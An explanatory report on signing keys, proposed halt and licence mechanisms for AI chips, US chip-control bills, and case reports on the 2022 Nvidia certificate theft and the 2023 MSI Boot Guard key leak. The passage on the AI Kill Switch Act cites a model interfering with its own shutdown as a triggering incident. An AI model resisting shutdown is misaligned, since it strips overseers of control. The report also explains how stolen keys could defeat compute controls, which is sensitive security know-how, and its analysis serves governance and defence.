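# Stolen hardware vendor signing keys and the risk of an unauthorised AI chip halt

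## What signing keys do and what a halt key would be

A signing key is a secret number that an organisation uses to produce digital signatures. Computers, phones and network equipment check these signatures before they install an update, load system software or carry out certain remote orders, so whoever holds the key has considerable control over what those machines do. Some researchers and policymakers want to use the same technique to let a regulator or another trusted authority stop AI chips, the specialised processors on which companies train and run large AI models. The authority could do this by sending the chips a signed order or by declining to renew a signed permission that they need to keep running.

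Petrie (2024) sees two uses for the design in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*. Smuggled or stolen chips would soon stop because they lacked permission to run, and a government could withhold permission if an AI system turned out to be very dangerous. Any such scheme makes the signing key worth stealing. A thief might use it to stop chips, for instance to disable a rival's data centres (an unauthorised halt), or to keep chips running after the rightful authority has tried to turn them off (a blocked halt).

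### How a signature works

Signing uses two keys, a private one that the owner keeps secret and a public one that anyone may have. RSA, a method from the 1970s, can be worked through on paper with small numbers. The owner picks two primes, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33. The public key is the pair 33 and 3. The private key is 7, chosen so that raising a number below 33 to the 7th power and then raising the result to the 3rd, keeping only the remainder after division by 33 each time, gives back the original number.

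To sign a message, the owner first uses a standard formula to reduce it to a short number, its digest. Suppose the digest is 4. The owner raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. A device that holds the public key receives the message and the signature. It raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder, 4, matches the message's digest, so the device accepts the message. If someone alters the message on the way and its digest becomes 5, the signature still yields 4, and the device rejects the message.

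Real keys differ mainly in size. Anyone can split 33 into 3 and 11 and work out the 7 from there, but a typical 2,048-bit RSA key uses a number more than 600 digits long, and nobody is publicly known to have split a number that large.

Suppose a thief copies the private key, 7. To sign the altered message, the thief raises 5 to the 7th power, gets 78,125, and finds a remainder of 14. The device raises 14 to the 3rd power, gets 2,744, finds a remainder of 5 and accepts the message. The owner would have produced the same 14, because the result doesn't depend on who does the arithmetic, where, or with what authority. Some newer methods mix a fresh random number into every signature, so two signatures on one message look different, but the check still establishes only that the signer had the private key. A device can therefore detect a theft only through outside information, such as a notice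 that the key is no longer valid. The owner may be slow to send that notice, because copying the key leaves the original in place.

### From the root of trust to the driver

The device must also start with the right public key. Manufacturers do this by storing the key, or a short fingerprint of it, in memory that nobody can rewrite after the device leaves the factory. This is the device's root of trust. When the device powers up, a small permanent program uses the key to check the firmware, the low-level software that starts the hardware. The firmware then checks the next piece of software, and so on up to the operating system, which checks the drivers, the programs it uses to control components such as graphics processors. Engineers call the early part of this sequence secure boot.

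A server with AI chips contains at least two such chains, one on the host computer, which ends with the driver, and one on the accelerator card. According to Nvidia's product brief for the H100, a data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit) released in 2022, a separate security device on the card authenticates the GPU's firmware before the GPU can start from it (quoted in Petrie).

The two chains matter because their keys differ in key scope, meaning the set of machines that accept a key's signature. A driver-signing key can reach any computer whose operating system trusts it, whatever its hardware, while a firmware-signing key reaches only the product lines built to accept it. But firmware runs beneath the operating system, so reinstalling the operating system does not remove forged firmware.

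### Certificates, expiry and replacement

Operating systems have built-in keys for a limited number of certificate authorities, organisations that verify identities, because they cannot carry a key for every software company. A software company sends its public key to one of these authorities, which checks the company's identity and issues a code-signing certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to that publisher. When a computer encounters a new driver, it checks the driver's signature against the certificate, and the certificate against the authority's key.

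Certificates expire, which limits how long a stolen key stays useful, though less than one might expect. Windows, for example, can accept a program after its certificate has expired if a trusted timestamp shows that the publisher signed it before then. Without this exception, old programs would stop installing when their certificates expired, but a thief can try to exploit such exceptions.

Revocation means making devices reject a key that they used to accept. A certificate authority publishes a list of cancelled certificates, and computers have to fetch it and act on it. Revoking a firmware key is harder because a device that is just starting up usually has no network connection. Manufacturers instead blow one-way fuses in the chip or ship an update that contains a list of banned keys. A related measure, rollback protection, blocks old firmware without revoking the key. The device keeps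 a counter that can only go up and refuses firmware with a lower version number. According to the same product brief, the H100 has both revocation and rollback protection.

Revoking a key also disables every legitimate program signed with it, unless the vendor first signs replacements and gets customers to install them. This gives vendors a reason to delay. Rotation, the replacement of one key by another, is easy or hard depending on where the old public key is stored. An operating system can receive a new one in a routine update. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal to scatter thousands of small off-switches across an AI chip, each with the public key in mask ROM, memory whose contents are fixed permanently at the factory. If the matching private key leaked, the chip's owner could not replace the public key.

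Many organisations keep their most valuable keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs on request and does not release the key. This prevents copying, but an intruder who takes over a computer that may send requests to the module can still obtain valid signatures for as long as the access lasts. A quorum signature addresses that problem because it is valid only if a set number of separate key holders take part. Petrie suggests that several regulators, or perhaps two thirds of an approved group, should have to sign each permission for an AI chip.

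### Three keys that could stop an AI chip

The most direct design is a halt command, a signed message instructing a running chip to stop. The chip stores the authority's public key, uses it to check the signature, and shuts down if the signature is valid. The command needs a route to the chip, and chips it cannot reach keep working. It also needs to contain a date or serial number so that the chip can reject an old command that someone has recorded and sent again.

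A usage licence turns this around. The chip stops by default, and a signed, expiring permission keeps it going, so that the authority halts a chip by doing nothing. Engineers call this a dead-man's switch. Petrie's design, which goes by the name of offline licensing, is the most explicit account of how a chip would check one. Each licence is a small file with a number of permitted clock cycles, the identity of one chip and a serial number, and the regulator signs it. At start-up, or when the previous allowance runs out, the chip looks for a licence and applies these tests:

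1. The identity in the licence must match the chip's own.
2. The serial number must be higher than that of any licence the chip has already used.
3. The allowance must be a sensible figure, for instance not a negative one.
4. The signature must match the regulator's public key.

If a licence passes, the chip records the licence's serial number, adds its allowance to a meter and starts work. The meter counts down with every clock cycle, and at zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last a little under eight days at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

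That duration determines how soon withholding a licence takes effect, and the hardware limits how short it can be. To prevent reuse, Petrie would like to record spent licences in one-way fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of these to spare. If each licence used up one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses and a working life of five years would need licences lasting at least 18 days. Chips without suitable memory could instead send the regulator a new request at every start and wait for a signed reply. This removes a weak point, the record of old licences, but makes the chips depend on a signing service that is always available.

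The third key, the vendor's firmware-signing key, already exists. A chip with secure boot runs whatever firmware carries a valid vendor signature, and that firmware could contain a halt command, a licence meter or neither. In Petrie's design the regulator's public key is itself part of the firmware, and only the vendor's signature protects it from alteration. Someone with the firmware-signing key could therefore replace the regulator's key or remove the meter altogether. They would still need to get the new firmware onto the machines, through the vendor's update channel or through access to each data centre.

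The effect of a theft would therefore depend on which of the three keys was stolen. A licence-signing key, for example, would be more directly useful for keeping chips running than for stopping them.

### What exists in December 2026

No AI chip on the market is publicly known to respond to a halt key. NVIDIA's blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and argues that such controls would create single points of failure. The post is the company's account of its own products and doesn't cover other makers' chips. It also doesn't address the possibility that a GPU without a kill switch can still accept a vendor-signed firmware update that adds one.

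Estimates differ on how quickly that could happen. In 2024 Petrie estimated that a firmware-only proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six. He thought this was probably simpler than the cryptocurrency mining limits that Nvidia put into its products in 2021, because a licence check does not need to tell one kind of work from another. Like other outsiders, he had little public documentation to go on, and he called his estimate rough. In April 2026 Ansari rated the feasibility of 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI. He placed on-chip metering of computation among those that still require research and development, which he defines as technically plausible but without working prototypes. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for wide deployment. The estimates differ partly because the longer one is for dedicated,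 hardened circuitry, while Petrie's is for a software stopgap that he admits physical tampering could defeat. On either view, halt functions for AI chips are still proposals.

Monitoring has moved faster. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the system covers more than 100,000 GPUs. It uses server data and signal delays to check whether chips are where they should be.

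### The two bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would write location checks into US law. Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill in June 2026. That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require that advanced AI chips sent abroad carry a way to verify that they have not been diverted. Audits at the customer's site would qualify, as would attestations by a reliable company, or a "ping" that estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to answer a trusted server. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of an earlier text, says the ping is accurate to about 50 miles and describes it as a software update that could not affect a chip's operation.

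The Action Fund also says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, which overstates the June text. That text provides that nothing in the section may be construed to direct the Secretary of Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This keeps the statute from becoming the legal basis for a halt key, but a vendor could still choose to add a kill switch, and the same passage leaves the Secretary's other enforcement powers under export-control law unchanged.

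The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42 to 0. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it, according to the same article.

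By early December the bill was close to a vote as part of the final defence package. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, signed off on 3 December. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), reported only that Scott had "signaled his support". Negotiators had not yet released the package, so the final language on kill switches could differ from the June version.

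The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, covers AI models, not chips. It would apply to companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use that ability after a serious incident, such as a model interfering with its own shutdown or unintended conduct that kills ten or more people. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to comply in the meantime.

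Such an order goes from a government department to a company, whose staff carry it out with the company's own controls. The bill places no duty on chipmakers, does not mention signatures, and does not say how a company should check that an order is genuine. To abuse this arrangement, an attacker would have to fool the company or break into its controls. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026).

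Neither bill would create a halt key. No theft of a halt key for AI chips is on record, most likely because no such key has existed. Firmware-signing keys are in daily use, and past thefts from other vendors are a fairly close comparison for them. The comparison is looser for keys that would sign halt commands or usage licences. Any estimate of the risk has to rely on analogy with vendor keys that leaked and with machines that attackers switched off through the owners' own management systems.

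## Case report: the Nvidia certificates stolen in 2022

In February 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into the network of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and copied internal files, including two code-signing certificates and their private keys. Within days, other people were using the keys to put valid Nvidia signatures on malware. The group also tried to force Nvidia to lift a restriction built into its graphics cards, which makes the case more relevant to halt keys than an ordinary certificate theft.

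### The break-in and the leak

The breach became known on 23 February, according to CyberScoop. A day later Lapsus$ announced that it had held administrator access to Nvidia systems for about a week and had taken 1 TB of data. According to *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* (2022), the group listed hardware schematics, driver source code, firmware, documentation and "everything about Falcon", a security technology inside Nvidia GPUs that is meant to prevent anyone from misprogramming them. The group released about 20 GB as proof. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* reports that this release included the two certificates.

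The group's first demand was for an update that would remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining from Nvidia's graphics cards. On 1 March it instead gave Nvidia until Friday 4 March to make all its current and future GPU drivers open source, and threatened to publish chip files and trade secrets otherwise, as PC Gamer's *Nvidia hackers leak employee credentials* describes. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022) found that the group had added little since the deadline passed, apart from announcing that it had also obtained source code from Samsung.

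Nvidia confirmed much less than the group claimed. Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident* quotes a spokesperson's statement that the intruder had taken employee credentials and "some NVIDIA proprietary information" and had begun to leak it. The company had no evidence of ransomware on its systems and expected no disruption to its business. It did not confirm the group's figure of 1 TB, and it did not answer CyberScoop's questions about a newspaper report that the incident had partially shut down its operations for two days.

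Outsiders could check some of the rest. SecurityWeek's *Credentials of 71,000 NVIDIA Employees Leaked Following Cyberattack* found that the email addresses and passwords of more than 71,000 people were circulating. That was almost four times the workforce Nvidia had reported in 2020, so the list presumably included many former employees. The theft of the signing keys was evident without Nvidia's confirmation, because people outside the company were soon producing valid signatures, which is possible only with the private keys. Those keys must therefore have been stored in a form that an intruder could copy. Paul Ducklin, replying to readers of the security company Sophos, raised the use of hardware security modules, which are designed to prevent such copying.

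### Why expired certificates still worked

One certificate had been valid from 2011 to 2014 and the other from 2015 to 2018, so both had expired years before the theft. They were still useful because of how Windows treats drivers. A driver runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can reach everything on the machine and switch off security software, so Windows by default refuses to load a driver without a trusted signature.

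Until 2016 a hardware company could sign its own drivers with a certificate from a commercial authority that Microsoft recognised. In July 2016 Microsoft (2016) announced that Windows 10, from version 1607, would load new kernel drivers only if Microsoft had signed them. The rule exempted computers upgraded from an earlier version of Windows, computers with Secure Boot turned off, and drivers whose certificates were issued before 29 July 2015 and led back to a recognised authority. Microsoft made these exceptions for compatibility, so that owners of older hardware would not have to wait for manufacturers to sign their drivers again.

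The last exception depends on when the authority issued the certificate, not on the driver's age, so malware from March 2022 qualified just like a graphics driver from 2012. The certificates' expiry did not prevent this, because Windows requires a trusted timestamp only for certificates issued after the cut-off, according to Bill Demirkapi, a security researcher at Zoom whom ITPro cites.

Both Nvidia certificates were issued before the cutoff for the stricter rules, the later one by two days, according to ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022). A slightly later issue date for that certificate would not have helped much, because all the malware seen in the first days used the other one, which had expired in 2014, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*.

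Early press reports differed on how many computers were at risk. *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* limited the danger of malicious drivers to older Windows systems, on the grounds that newer ones require an "extended validation" certificate, which involves a more thorough identity check of the applicant. But Microsoft explained in 2016 that Windows has no special requirement for such certificates, and that the exemption for old certificates covers fresh installations with Secure Boot on. The view that newer systems were also at risk is therefore better supported.

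### What attackers signed, and what defenders could do

The first malicious files with Nvidia signatures appeared one day after the leak, according to ThreatDown. Researchers found them on VirusTotal, a website that runs uploaded files through many antivirus programs. Florian Roth found Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from a computer's memory, and Kernel Driver Utility, which can be used to take over processes. Mehmet Ergene found more, including a remote-control program aimed at the chat service Discord. Vumetric's *Malware now using stolen NVIDIA code signing certificates* (2022) also reports backdoors and Cobalt Strike beacons, which are implants from a commercial attack-simulation tool that criminals also use.

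These finds show that people could use the keys and did so quickly. They are weaker evidence of the number of victims, since anyone can upload a file to VirusTotal, including a researcher testing whether antivirus programs detect it. The signature made a decisive difference only for drivers. It helped ordinary programs such as Mimikatz modestly, because Windows runs unsigned applications anyway, with more conspicuous warnings.

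Defenders had several ways to respond, and none of them was complete:

- The certificate authority could revoke the certificates, but ThreatDown expected Microsoft to hesitate over the necessary Windows update, which could block genuine Nvidia drivers.
- Administrators could set a policy in Windows Defender Application Control that restricts which Nvidia drivers may load. David Weston, a Microsoft vice president, published guidance on this, but Tom's Hardware described it as an advanced configuration process, so home users were unlikely to attempt it.
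- Security teams could search their systems for files that carried the two certificates. Roth and Ergene published the search rules for this.
- Antivirus software could still recognise the malware by its contents, whatever its signature.

The abuse continued at a low level for years. abuse.ch's *MalwareBazaar Database*, a public collection of submitted malware samples, records 45 matches for Roth's rule, the first on 7 March 2022 and the last on 19 March 2026. The rule matches programs that carry the leaked certificate and were compiled after the theft. A match does not show that any computer accepted the file, so the figure is not a count of attacks.

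Meanwhile, other attackers were exploiting the same exemption with other companies' old keys. Cisco Talos' *old certificate new signature* describes thousands of malicious drivers whose makers got past Microsoft's checks this way. A single file on the code-sharing site GitHub held more than a dozen old certificates with their keys and passwords. Microsoft blocked every certificate that Talos reported but left the exemption in place.

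Microsoft closed the gap by default only in 2026. It announced in *Advancing Windows driver security* (Waxman, 2026) that, from the April 2026 update, current versions of Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025 would stop trusting drivers from the old programme, except for an allow list of reputable ones. Waxman conceded that the programme had required driver authors to guard their own private keys, and that this had led to abuse and credential theft.

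Even this change does not take effect immediately. Each computer starts in an evaluation mode that blocks nothing. It moves to enforcement after 100 hours of use and three restarts (two on a server), provided it has not loaded any driver that the new policy would forbid. Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy* explains that loading such a driver resets the count to zero. A computer that depends on an old driver may therefore never leave evaluation mode, and a malicious driver loaded during the evaluation would presumably reset the count too. More than four years after the leak, an attacker can still use a certificate that expired in 2014 on some machines, and revocation is similarly slow for vendor keys in general.

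### The demand to remove the mining limiter

Lapsus$'s original demand is the part of the case most like a dispute over halt keys. In early 2021 gamers could hardly find graphics cards, because people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying them in bulk. Nvidia responded by adding a limiter to the software for the RTX 3060, which went on sale on 25 February 2021. The limiter was designed to detect Ethereum mining and halve the card's speed at that task (Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). In May Nvidia extended it to newly made cards of three other models, labelled "Lite Hash Rate" (Nvidia's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*). Cards that customers had already bought kept their full speed.

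Brian Del Rizzo of Nvidia wrote that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware prevented removal of the mining limit. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* cited this remark a month later, after Nvidia had released a test driver for developers that contained internal code and lifted the limit on the RTX 3060 in some configurations. The protection relied on signature checks, as AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* points out, and this driver passed them because Nvidia had made and signed it. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but other websites already had copies.

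A year later Lapsus$ wanted Nvidia to do the same thing on purpose. In messages that Sophos reproduced, the group told the company to "push an update for all 30 series firmware" that would remove every mining limit, or it would leak the stolen folder of hardware files. It also offered a bypass tool for sale. Sophos noted that these two plans did not fit together well, since nobody would pay for the tool if Nvidia gave in, and doubted how much of what the group said was true.

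Nvidia does not appear to have given in, since its cards still had the limiter that spring. Mining software gradually got around it. On 7 May 2022 the mining company NiceHash said that its program could fully unlock some of the restricted cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). Later that month the program reached 90% of full speed on the newest cards, which Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* describes as the last to be unlocked. It is not publicly known whether the stolen files helped anyone write such programs.

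The limiter lost its purpose on 15 September 2022, when Ethereum switched to a method of validating transactions that does not need GPUs. About a month later Nvidia removed the limiter in driver 522.25 without mentioning the change in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) tested the driver by mining Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency that uses nearly the same calculation, on an RTX 3080 Ti. The card went from 75 to more than 103 million attempts per second. TechPowerUp interpreted the removal as an effort to sell off old stock. PC Gamer thought this made little sense, because mining had become unprofitable and few miners were left to buy the cards. Neither explanation involves the extortion, which had ended more than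 seven months earlier.

Lapsus$ did not need Nvidia's firmware-signing key for its plan, because it was trying to make Nvidia use the key on the group's behalf. The equivalent for AI chips would be an attacker who blackmails a regulator or vendor into issuing licences or releasing firmware without a halt function. A hardware security module would not prevent this, because authorised staff would make the signing request. A quorum signature would help somewhat, because the attacker would have to pressure several organisations at once. The attempt against Nvidia failed, but the stakes were low on both sides, and the company could refuse without endangering anyone.

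Only some of the limiter's technical history applies to Petrie's licence check. The limiter had to recognise one kind of work, which the licence check would not need to do. According to PC Gamer, miners exploited this weakness by running Ethereum alongside a second currency that the limiter did not slow, which gave them a card's full performance. That trick would not work against a meter that counts every clock cycle. But a licence meter would still be defeated if the vendor mistakenly signed and released firmware without it, as happened to the limiter with the developer driver of March 2021.

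### From Nvidia's signature to Microsoft's

In the best-documented criminal use of the stolen certificates, a group tried to switch off security software before a ransomware attack. In December 2022 Sophos's *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* described the intrusion, which took place at a Sophos customer. Investigators found a malicious driver and a loader, a small program that installed it. The two files worked together to shut down security programs. A related copy found elsewhere came with a list of 186 program names to look for, 29 of them connected with Sophos. Sophos's products withstood the driver, and the investigators removed the intruders before they could deploy any ransomware. Based on their tools, Sophos linked the intruders to earlier attacks with Cuba ransomware.

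The attackers had changed their method during the year. In February the security company Mandiant had seen them use a genuine Avast antivirus driver with a security flaw. By August another security company, Palo Alto Networks, was reporting that they used their own driver, signed with the leaked Nvidia certificate. The driver that Sophos recovered was signed by Microsoft, which signs hardware makers' drivers after testing them and scanning them for malware.

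Sophos interpreted this as a climb up a "trust pyramid", from stolen certificates to ones of doubtful origin and then to one of the most trusted in Windows, but its own data suggest a less orderly sequence. It found eleven related drivers and listed the date on which each was uploaded to VirusTotal. Three with Microsoft signatures were uploaded in August, the one with the Nvidia signature on 20 September, and four more with Microsoft signatures in October. The other three, uploaded in July and September, had certificates of two Chinese companies, Zhuhai Liancheng Technology and Beijing JoinHope Image Technology. (Both names also occur in the collection of leaked certificates that Talos found on GitHub.) Upload dates are only a rough guide to when attackers used a file, but the group probably had several signatures available at once and used whichever one worked.

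Sophos describes the Nvidia certificate as already revoked at the time of the September upload, so the attackers still thought it might be useful. They may have been counting on computers without up-to-date revocation information, or on a weakness in the driver check. *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* cites research by Demirkapi reporting that the check did not enforce revocation.

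Sophos could not say how the attackers obtained Microsoft's signature, only that they "somehow" managed it. It did not suggest that anybody had stolen a Microsoft key. It seems more likely that the attackers got the malicious driver through the ordinary submission process and Microsoft signed it itself. In that case, better protection for the private key would have made no difference. Microsoft published an advisory on the day Sophos reported its findings, and Mandiant and another firm, SentinelOne, had investigated the same activity independently.

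### Whether a firmware key was taken

The two certificates were for signing Windows software, so their key scope did not include the GPU's own firmware. Most AI data centres run Linux, where the Windows rules for drivers do not apply. The keys also did not give anyone access to a computer. In the attack that Sophos investigated, the intruders were already on the customer's network, and their loader had to copy the driver onto each machine and start it there. If chips accepted halt commands over a network, an attacker with a stolen halt key would not need to break into each machine first, so the Nvidia case may understate the harm such a key could do.

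A theft of Nvidia's firmware-signing key would be a much closer precedent. The published accounts of the leak mention firmware, source code and documents about Falcon, but no such key. Knowing how a signature check works does not let anyone pass it without the private key.

The behaviour of Lapsus$ also suggests that it had no firmware-signing key. If it had been able to sign firmware for the RTX 30 series, it could have made the update it wanted and given it to miners, but it demanded that Nvidia make one. The bypass tool it did release worked, according to the group, without changing the card's firmware. This evidence is indirect, because Lapsus$ might have had a key without recognising it, or kept it to sell. The release that researchers examined contained about 20 GB of the 1,000 GB the group claimed to have taken, and Nvidia has confirmed only the theft of credentials and unspecified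 proprietary information. There is no evidence that anyone took a firmware-signing key, but there is also no public inventory of the stolen files that would rule it out.

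## Case report: the Intel Boot Guard keys leaked from MSI in 2023

In spring 2023 an extortion group published files it had stolen from MSI, a Taiwanese maker of laptops, motherboards and graphics cards. The files included private keys that MSI used to sign firmware. Outsiders could test these keys and confirm that they were real, whereas it is uncertain whether Lapsus$ took such a key from Nvidia. Some of the MSI keys were for Boot Guard, an Intel technology that uses fuses to tie a computer permanently to its manufacturer's key. MSI cannot replace those keys on computers it has already sold.

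### How Boot Guard checks a computer

A PC keeps its firmware in a flash memory chip on the motherboard. Software can rewrite this chip, as firmware updates do, and so can a person who opens the case and attaches a programming device. Boot Guard is meant to catch firmware that did not come from the computer's maker before any of it runs. People often confuse it with UEFI Secure Boot, which acts later and checks operating-system software.

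Intel has not documented Boot Guard publicly, so the clearest account comes from outsiders who reverse-engineered it. *Leaked Intel Boot Guard Keys* (2022), by the firmware security company Binarly, describes a chain that depends on two key pairs, called the "root key" and the "policy key" here. Both belong to the computer's maker. Steps 1 to 3 take place before the computer leaves the factory, and the others happen every time someone turns it on.

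1. The maker computes a fingerprint of the public root key and records it by blowing one-way fuses in the chipset.
2. The maker uses the private root key to sign the key manifest, a small file that holds a fingerprint of the public policy key.
3. The maker uses the private policy key to sign the boot policy manifest, a file that holds a fingerprint of the initial boot block, the part of the firmware that runs first.
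4. At power-on the processor finds these files in the flash chip and loads a checking program into protected memory of its own. Intel wrote and signed this program, and the processor verifies it through a fingerprint of Intel's, which is also in fuses.
5. The checking program reads the public root key from the key manifest and compares its fingerprint with the fuses. If the two match, it uses the key to verify the manifest's signature. It then checks the boot policy manifest in the same way, against the fingerprint in the key manifest.
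6. It computes the fingerprint of the initial boot block and compares it with the one in the boot policy manifest. If they match, the firmware starts and takes over the checking of whatever comes next. If anything fails, the computer does not start.

The two levels let a manufacturer recover from some leaks. It can use one root key for a whole series of products and a separate policy key for each model. If a policy key leaks, the manufacturer creates a new one, signs a new key manifest that names it, and sends both out in a firmware update. But the old key manifest still has a valid signature, so the computer must also refuse old versions. The manifest contains a security version number, presumably for this purpose.

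### Why MSI cannot issue a new root key

No such repair exists for the root key. If MSI created a new root key and signed an update with it, the new key's fingerprint would not match the one stored in the fuses of customers' computers. Any computer that installed the update would then fail to start.

Blowing more fuses would not help, even if the chipset allowed it. A fuse can change in only one direction, say from 0 to 1, so the new fingerprint would need a 1 everywhere the old one has a 1. About half the bits in a 256-bit fingerprint are 1s, so a new key would fit by chance about once in 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, far more than any computer could make.

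The manufacturer must therefore keep signing every update for that computer with the stolen key. The version number does not protect the computer, because a thief with the root key can sign a manifest with a higher one. Binarly concluded that a product whose root key has leaked is "compromised forever" and that its owner should treat it as a computer without Boot Guard. The owner can only replace the hardware or try to keep attackers away from the flash chip.

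### The breach

Money Message, then a new group, broke into MSI in March 2023, claimed to have taken 1.5 TB of source code, firmware and databases, and demanded $4 million, according to BleepingComputer. It also boasted on its website, "we have private keys". Sophos quoted this in April and noted that MSI had neither confirmed nor denied what was stolen.

MSI confirmed a cyberattack on part of its information systems in a short statement, which Guru3D (2023) dates to 7 April. The company reported no significant effect on its finances and urged customers to get firmware only from its official website, but it did not mention keys. The firmware advice suggests that MSI feared forged updates, and Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* (2023) interpreted it the same way.

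MSI did not pay, and by early May the group was publishing the files. Alex Matrosov, Binarly's chief executive, announced on 4 May that they contained "a vast number of private keys", according to iTnews' *MSI Boot Guard keys leaked*. Binarly posted the public halves of the keys on GitHub with a list of the affected products.

Researchers could identify the affected products without MSI's help. Anyone who has a private key can work out the public one, and manufacturers store the public Boot Guard keys uncompressed in every firmware file they offer for download. Researchers could therefore search those files for the public key's bytes. A match proves that the leaked key fits that product.

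*Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025), a review of this and similar leaks, gives the most detailed count of the leaked keys. It identifies three kinds of key in the MSI files. The last column of the table draws on Kaspersky's *MSI leak* for the image-signing and Boot Guard keys.

| Kind of key | Number leaked | Products found | What the key signs | Can the maker withdraw it? |
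|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-signing key | 27 | 57 from MSI | Update files | Yes, over months or years |
| Boot Guard key | 4 | 116 from MSI | The manifests that the computer checks at power-on | No |
| Intel OEM key | 1 | 14 from several makers | Parts of the firmware, and tokens that unlock debugging | Unclear |

The image-signing and Boot Guard keys are useful at different stages of an attack. Matrosov told BleepingComputer that an attacker could use an image-signing key to make a malicious update that MSI's own update tools would install. A Boot Guard key would then let the altered firmware pass the Boot Guard check at the next startup. Replacing the image-signing keys blocks the easier way to install altered firmware, but the firmware would still run if an attacker installed it another way.

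### 116 products or 166

Reports of the leak differ on how many products had exposed Boot Guard keys. Matrosov's post of 4 May gave 166, according to iTnews, and Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) repeated that figure in July. Tom's Hardware's *Boot Guard Keys From MSI Hack Posted, Endangering PCs* (2023) took the same figure from the list on GitHub. But BleepingComputer reported that the list Binarly had released contained 116 devices, and Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* (2023) also gave 116.

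The lower figure is better. Matrosov himself used it in 2025, when he and Fabio Pagani re-examined the leaks with newer data. The two numbers differ by a single digit, so 166 may have started as a typing error that others copied, though that is a guess. Both figures count models, so the number of individual computers must be much larger. Most of the names on the list, such as Stealth, Raider and Prestige, are MSI laptop series, so the leak had little direct bearing on data centres.

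### Intel's reply and the dispute over other vendors

In his early statements, Matrosov described effects well beyond MSI. On 5 May he wrote that an "Intel OEM private key" had leaked and that the entire ecosystem would feel the effects. (An OEM, or original equipment manufacturer, is the company whose brand is on the computer.) He added that Boot Guard might not be effective on certain devices with Intel's 11th-, 12th- and 13th-generation processors.

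Intel said on 8 May that it was investigating, that system manufacturers generate Boot Guard OEM keys, and that these were not Intel signing keys (full statement in ServeTheHome's *Intel BootGuard OEM Private Key Allegedly Leaked* (2023)). This fits the chain described above, in which Intel's own key signs only the checking program. There is no sign that Intel's key leaked, which would have been far more serious.

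But the statement did not address why one key from MSI's files also worked on other companies' computers. Binarly found this key, the Intel OEM key, in source code from both MSI and ASUS, and then on devices from HP, Lenovo, AOPEN, CompuLab and Star Labs. Besides signing parts of the firmware, the key can authorise what Intel calls an "orange unlock", which lets the key's holder take control of the manufacturer's firmware through a USB port. Binarly thought the key might be left over from pre-production work. Finished hardware should reject such a key, but Binarly found it on products that people could buy.

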